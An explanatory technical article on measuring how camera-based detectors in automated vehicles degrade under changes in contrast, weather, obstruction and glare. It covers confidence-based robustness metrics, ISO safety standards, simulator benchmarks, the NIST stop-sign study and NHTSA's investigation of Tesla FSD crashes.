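### Confidence in a traffic-light detector

A detector's confidence scores can show a decline before any box disappears. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for examining a traffic-light detector at the car supplier Bosch. The detector is a version of SSD that sorts lights into red, green, yellow and off. In 2021, several of the same engineers proposed a robustness measure that needs no labels and tried it on their traffic-light detector.

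The measure compares the distribution of confidences on clean images, *P*, with the distribution *Pₛ* on images altered at strength *s*. The main version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following over all confidence values *v*:

*D* = sum of *P*(*v*) · log(*P*(*v*)/*Pₛ*(*v*))

*D* is 0 when the distributions are identical. Suppose 80% of confidences are above 0.5 on clean images. If a mild loss of contrast reduces this share to 50%, then

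*D* = 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

using natural logarithms and only these two groups. If a stronger loss reduces the share to 20%, *D* is 0.83. The tester repeats the calculation at increasing strengths, and a detector whose *D* stays small counts as robust.

The results were comparable to robustness scores computed with labels, both on the traffic-light detector and on public detectors and datasets. The engineers also swapped the two distributions in the formula and tried a symmetric alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Neither change made a significant difference to which detector ranked as most robust, but all the versions rely on confidence falling when errors increase.

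A confidently wrong detector breaks that assumption. The detector in *VATLD* ranks its boxes by their highest score for any class except background. Suppose it labels a red light as red with a confidence of 0.95 on the clean image, and as green with the same confidence after darkening. If the test uses this highest score, *D* is 0 and the detector passes, although the car might drive through a red light. Comparing the class labels as well would catch this error, but not a red light that the detector labels green in both images.

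Pooling confidences over many images can also hide flips. If the confidence for one light falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while the confidence for another rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the distribution stays the same.

Experiments with street images suggest that confidence can fall much less than accuracy. In *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021) added noise and blur to images for a YOLOv3 detector. On the altered images, its average confidence fell from 0.953 to 0.858, while its error rate nearly doubled, from 0.141 to about 0.27. An alarm set to go off when average confidence fell below 0.8 would have missed this change.

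One likely reason is that an average over reported boxes leaves out objects the detector no longer reports. If blur makes the detector miss five of ten cars and lowers its confidence in the others from 0.95 to 0.90, the average falls by only 0.05. Khandal and Vidyarthi suggest a higher confidence threshold to reduce errors, but this would remove even more correct detections.

In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) try to predict a detector's errors. They altered labelled photographs in 17 ways and trained a small network to estimate recall, precision and false alarms at every confidence threshold. The trained network makes these estimates from the detector's internal features for a single unlabelled image. The best threshold for their person detector, a small YOLOv10, ranged from about 0.27 on nearly clean images to 0.05 on heavily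 pixelated ones, so the same confidence score can mean very different things depending on image quality.

Choosing the threshold from the network's estimates gave an average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 0.660, compared with 0.641 for a threshold fixed on clean images and 0.662 for the best threshold for each kind of change. This recovers most of the possible gain, but the test used the same kinds of change as the training, and a car on the road would also meet others.

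### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. Its examples include a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, so it would cover a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults, which would include a camera whose electronics fail and overexpose every frame.

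Under ISO 21448, low sun is a triggering condition, and the missed pedestrian is an output insufficiency of one component. The miss may not lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, because radar might detect the same pedestrian. The standard includes clauses on finding triggering conditions for sensors, judging whether the system's response is acceptable, and verifying the sensing part of the system.

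The ISO standard allows acceptance criteria to be qualitative or quantitative. One example is a limit of one accident per *X* kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, but the standard gives no value for *X*. Its scope describes it as an argument framework with guidance. Neither the scope nor the definition of an acceptance criterion gives a limit for brightness, contrast or sharpness. All four annexes are informative, so a figure in one of them would not be binding.

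Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI components in road vehicles, developers should derive safety requirements for a component and support them with evidence about its data, design and testing. The specification's scope, too, describes a process and sets no limits on image quality. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a contrast factor of 0.4 by citing either document's scope. It has to explain why that value covers the conditions in which the car will drive.

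A written criterion could read: "For contrast factors from 1 to 0.4 on this camera's street images, the detector loses fewer than 1% of the pedestrians it finds on clean images, at a threshold that gives at most one false alarm per 100 clean images." To support the 1% figure with 95% confidence at a given contrast factor, a tester needs 299 independently chosen pedestrians and no losses, by the same calculation as for random settings. If the detector loses one pedestrian, the tester needs 473 in total. These numbers are valid only if the tester fixed the sample size and the permitted number of losses beforehand, since adding pedestrians until the detector passes would make it too easy to pass.

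## From missed detections to unsafe driving

A detector that stops detecting 1% of pedestrians when contrast drops may cause many accidents or none. The number depends on how far away the pedestrians are, how long each miss lasts, and whether another sensor detects them. A component test, which runs the perception network alone on stored images, cannot determine these factors. In a system test, the network's output controls a car's steering or braking, usually in a simulator. The test is closed-loop if each command changes the next camera image.

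### Thirty-two image changes and two driving systems

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) ran both kinds of test in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. Their literature search found 38 types of image change, which they reduced to 32 by dropping those that were unusable. Some, such as turning the picture upside down, made it useless for driving. Zoom blur was too slow, taking 96 milliseconds per image when the faster of their two simulators produces an image every 33 milliseconds.

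The two systems tested, SegFormer and DAVE-2, do not output bounding boxes. SegFormer, a transformer, assigns a class to every pixel. It was tested on single images from Virtual KITTI, a computer-rendered version of some KITTI streets, and scored by IoU, here the overlap between predicted and true areas averaged over classes. DAVE-2 is a small convolutional network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. It drove in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, the second of which models a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car.

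To set the intensity levels, the researchers strengthened each change until they could no longer understand the scene. They used the last setting before that point as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. The maximum is a rough human limit, based on the researchers' own judgment rather than an experiment with participants.

DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each of the five levels, so each percentage for a changed image in the table covers 50 drives.

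| Change | SegFormer IoU, average | SegFormer IoU, worst level | Udacity drives completed | Donkey Car drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 0.65 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 | 90% | 52% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 0.64 | 60% | 94% |
| Defocus blur | 0.57 | 0.47 | 96% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.29 | 54% | 90% |
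| Snow | 0.64 | 0.56 | 30% | 96% |

Brightness, contrast and sharpening hardly affected SegFormer, even at the highest level. DAVE-2 also handled brightness changes well, but contrast caused 24 failures in Donkey Car and five in Udacity, while sharpening caused three in Donkey Car and 20 in Udacity. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute these differences to how the two simulators model a car's movement. Training could also be a cause, because they trained a separate copy of DAVE-2 on each simulator's images. They describe their contrast change as increasing differences in luminance, so these results may not apply to the loss of contrast in fog or at dusk.

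The completed drives were less steady too. In Udacity, a measure of how much the car wandered within its lane rose from 2.8% on clean images to 12% with changed brightness, 16% with changed contrast and 19% with sharpening. All 32 changes increased it, including those that caused no failures. Editing each image delays the steering command, which may cause some of the wandering.

### Do errors on images predict failures on the road?

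Results from the two tests are barely correlated. Impulse noise was among the worst changes for SegFormer but caused only two failures in 100 drives. Snow hardly affected SegFormer but caused 35 failures in 50 Udacity drives. Across the 31 rows of results that cover both systems, the correlation between SegFormer's average IoU and the share of completed drives is about 0.1 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car.

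These results do not show that image tests are useless, because the study did not run both image and driving tests on any one network, and SegFormer and DAVE-2 perform different tasks. Even the results from the two simulators correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 over the same changes, although both used DAVE-2. To find out how well image errors predict crashes, a tester would have to measure one detector's misses on stored images and then let the same detector control the braking.

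There are still good reasons to expect a gap between average error on single images and driving safety, because the average doesn't show whether errors persist or cancel out. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres a second and a network that processes 20 images a second steers it 2 degrees off course. If the error lasts for one image, the car moves less than 2 centimetres sideways. If it lasts for two seconds, the car moves 70 centimetres and may leave its lane. A steady change in contrast can push the steering the same way every time, whereas errors from random noise may partly cancel out because the noise differs from image to image.

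A system test can also hide a perception failure. In the 2020 CARLA runs, a car with a completely black camera image still finished some of its drives because nothing was in the way. A component test is better for measuring what the network can detect, while a system test is better for checking whether detection failures affect driving on a given route.

### Retraining on edited images

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained both networks further on edited images and tested them in simulated weather. For SegFormer, they edited images of a street that was new to the network. Its IoU rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.66 to 0.72 in clear weather. The gain in clear weather suggests that the new street helped by itself, but the researchers did not train a comparison model on the unedited images. The new street could also explain the similar gains in the morning,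 at sunset and under cloud, but probably not the much larger gain in rain. Rain was not among the edits, so this gain is the study's best evidence that training on artificial changes helps with a condition the training did not include.

The DAVE-2 tests added two new roads and applied the edits during the drives. A conventional controller that knew the road's exact course recorded the correct commands. The table shows the percentage of test roads completed in Udacity, with the four dark settings listed from lightest to darkest.

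| Conditions | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64 | 78 |
| Dawn | 57 | 64 |
| Moonlight | 21 | 78 |
| Starlight | 21 | 78 |
| Dark and overcast | 50 | 85 |
| Fog | 14 | 57 |
| Rain | 42 | 78 |
| Snow | 35 | 78 |

The paper misprints 50% as 5% for the dark, overcast setting before retraining, and its text reports a gain of up to 80 points. The gain was probably 35 points, because the paper lists seven failures in that setting, which is half of the 14 roads that fit all its other percentages.

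Retraining helped in every condition, and in moonlight and starlight it raised the number of completed roads from 3 to 11. The gain in clear weather suggests that the two extra roads could account for some of this improvement. The retrained network also steered less smoothly. In clear weather, its wandering rose from 2.3% to 5.2%, which passengers might notice even if the car stayed on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that the gains may not carry over to real roads, since the training and the test both took place in a simulator.

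### How late is too late?

A simulated drive shows that a car failed, but often not which detection caused it. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose a test between the two. They recorded how confident several detectors were as a car approached a stop sign, and checked whether the confidence was high enough while the car could still stop. The stopping distance in metres is

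*s* · *r*/3.6 + *s*²/(250 · *f*)

where *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* is the reaction time in seconds and *f* is the friction between tyres and road. The part before the plus sign is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the rest is the braking distance. The number 250 is a rounded 254, which follows from the physics of constant braking and the conversion from metres per second.

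At 48.29 km/h (30 miles an hour) and with a reaction time of one second, the car travels 13.41 metres before it brakes. On dry asphalt, with *f* = 0.75, braking takes another 12.44 metres, for a total of 25.85 metres. On wet asphalt, with *f* = 0.25, braking takes 37.31 metres, for a total of 50.72 metres. The paper gives 25.84 metres for the dry road and uses 25.55 metres in the simulations, but these differences are too small to matter.

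The same formula gives the effect of a late detection. The next table lists the car's speed when it reaches the sign or, if it stops in time, how far it is from the sign.

| Sign first detected at | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | stops 34 metres before | stops 9 metres before |
| 40 metres | stops 14 metres before | 26 km/h |
| 30 metres | stops 4 metres before | 36 km/h |
| 20 metres | 33 km/h | 44 km/h |
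| 10 metres | 48 km/h | 48 km/h |

At 10 metres, the car passes the sign before it has begun to brake.

Two choices make the NIST test more lenient than it looks. Vassilev and colleagues call braking from 48 km/h in 12.4 metres a comfortable stop, but it takes a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. At a gentler 3 metres per second squared, the car would need about 43 metres in all. They also applied the dry-road distance to every simulation, including those in heavy rain. A run in the rain could therefore pass at 25.55 metres even though the car would slide past the sign.

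### Five detectors and a safe region

The NIST test combines five detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, an earlier transformer detector. All five were trained on COCO's everyday photographs, and the researchers did not train them further on street images. At each distance, the researchers set any confidence below 0.20 to 0, then compute the mean of the five confidences and their standard deviation, which measures how much the detectors disagree.

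A distance is in the safe region if it is greater than the stopping distance and the mean there is at least 0.75. The mean has to reach 0.75 before the car reaches the stopping distance, then stay at or above 0.75 as the car gets closer. If it drops again, the car might stop braking.

| Confidences of the five detectors | Mean | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | pass |
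| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.36 | fail |
| 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0 | 0 | fail |

In these invented examples, one detector's miss makes the whole group fail, although a car using any of the other four would have detected the sign. The five detectors agree perfectly whether they all detect the sign or all miss it, so the standard deviation is of little use without the mean. The mean is best understood as measuring how hard the scene is for detectors in general. Vassilev and colleagues chose 0.75 for this scenario and do not propose it as a general safety limit.

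### Fog, darkness and a hidden stop sign

The researchers ran 972 simulated approaches in CARLA, with three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four degrees of obstruction in front of the sign. Another 1,056 approaches had harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including graffiti and an altered sign. In clear weather with the sign fully visible, the mean passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising.

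Fog density and the sun's height affected detection more than the other weather settings did. YOLOv8's confidence fell steadily as fog increased from 0 to 67%, at every degree of obstruction. The standard deviation was highest in the densest fog with the sun at its lowest position, 10 degrees below the horizon, so "low sun" in this result means night rather than glare. In one later example, the sun is straight ahead and supposedly dazzles the camera, but its listed height is also 10 degrees below the horizon, so the example is poor evidence about glare.

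The paper describes eight failures in detail. In each, the sign had a problem besides the weather. Five of the failures allow a rough comparison.

| Sign | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 metres | Lasting confidence of 0.75 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly behind an ambulance | clear day | about 0 | 13.6 metres |
| Partly behind an ambulance | rainy night | about 0 | 12.6 metres |
| Partly behind an ambulance | night, cloud, rain and fog | about 0 | 11 to 12 metres |
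| Altered colours and texture | clear day | 0.40 | 8 metres |
| Altered colours and texture | dense fog, sun 10 degrees high | 0.02 | 11 to 12 metres |

With the ambulance in the way, night and rain delayed detection by only about a metre. The ambulance caused most of the delay, since even on a clear day the car was far too close by the time of detection. With the altered sign, fog and low light reduced the confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to almost nothing, yet the detectors became reliably confident earlier than on the clear day. These cases show that obstruction and bad weather can each delay detection, but not how much a change in light alone would delay it. The paper also doesn't report how many approaches failed, so it gives no failure rate.

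CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather effects are simple, and its cameras produce sharp pictures even at high speed.

In a real-road check, a person drove a test car towards a stop sign twice while another person partly blocked the sign. At 10 miles an hour, the mean stayed above 0.75 from 28 to about 12 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered by 7 metres, just outside the 6-metre stopping distance. At 25 miles an hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within the 19-metre stopping distance, and the mean reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. The drives support the findings on obstruction and unstable confidence, but not those on fog or darkness, because neither drive varied the light or the weather.

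### What a single frame leaves out

Recall on single images does not distinguish brief misses, which a tracker can bridge, from misses that last as long as the sun is low. A tracker could not have helped in the faster NIST drive, but it could probably have bridged the sudden drop in the slower one, because the detectors had given high confidence scores for 16 metres and stop signs do not move.

The distance at which a detector misses an object matters as much as how long it misses it. At 48 km/h and ten images a second, a car travels 6.7 metres during five missed frames. If the misses begin when a stop sign is 60 metres away, the car can still stop easily on a dry road. If they begin at 30 metres, the detector finds the sign at 23 metres and the car stops too late. Recall doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every object the same weight, whether it is 15 metres away or 80. During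 a sweep, a tester can also record the distance at which the detector first finds each object and compare it with the stopping distance.

Editing finished images also bypasses the camera's automatic exposure, which would usually correct a moderate loss of brightness within a few frames. In a sweep, or in a simulator that edits each frame after capture, the picture stays dark for the whole test. Such a test is therefore too harsh for ordinary changes in daylight, though it may be briefly realistic for sudden changes. If a camera takes half a second to adjust at the end of a tunnel, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres with a badly exposed picture.

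Other sensors can make up for a camera's misses. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light and radar uses radio waves, so poor camera exposure affects neither. If the camera and the radar each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, only 1% go undetected by both. Bad weather weakens this protection because it can affect several sensors at once. Vassilev and colleagues note that water droplets interfere with lidar in heavy rain. Lidar and radar are also little help in reading the colour of a traffic light. The NIST test car carried both, but the researchers used only its camera, so their results don't show what a car using all three sensors would do.

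### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Crashes on public roads show what can happen when a car relies only on cameras. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but the driver has to supervise it.

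In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The case now covers nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The alleged defect is that FSD fails to recognise that its view has deteriorated and to warn the driver properly, so a car that missed a truck in glare but warned its driver in time would not have this defect.

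NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the findings up to the upgrade. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view is degraded. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

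Tesla began work on an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says that a new capability called "direct photon-counting" eliminates glare problems. The name suggests that the network uses sensor readings from before the camera's usual processing. This could preserve detail that tone mapping compresses, but not detail that the sensor has clipped.

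The latest document in the case is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, with a response due by 12 August. The agency asks how photon-counting works, which cars have it, and whether it would have helped in each crash. It also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and about a 2024 update that changed the warning for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. None of these documents concludes that a defect exists.

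The crashes are evidence that conditions which spoil a camera image can contribute to serious accidents, even when the system has several cameras and a human supervisor. They are much weaker evidence about sensitivity to brightness or contrast alone, because the agency's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can overcome. The agency's examples of such conditions are ordinary darkness, which headlights can deal with, and light shining into the camera, which a change of exposure may correct.

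Glare also combines several changes. Suppose a dark car has a pixel value of 60 and the road a value of 120, and stray sunlight in the lens adds 180 to both. The road clips at 255, and the difference between them shrinks from 60 to 15. If the camera halves its exposure and pixel values are proportional to light, the values become 120 and 150. Neither value clips now, but the difference is still only 30. A brightness sweep alone would miss this remaining loss of contrast.

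The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate. The agency asks Tesla for the miles driven each month with and without FSD, but not for the miles driven in fog or glare, so even complete answers would leave the risk per mile in poor visibility unknown. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes. The known cases were selected because they ended in a crash, so they exclude drives through the same glare that ended safely.

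Tesla's answers could be more informative than the crash count. The agency wants to know how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. At 70 miles an hour, the NIST formula gives a stopping distance of 99 metres on a dry road. If glare reduced the detection distance for a stationary car from 150 metres to 80, the system could not stop in time. A warning two seconds before impact would not let the driver stop in time either, because the stationary car would be only 63 metres away. The requested videos could help link such crashes to image tests. An engineer could measure the contrast between the vehicle ahead and its background in the last seconds before a crash, apply the same loss of contrast to clear images, and check whether the detector misses the vehicles in them too.
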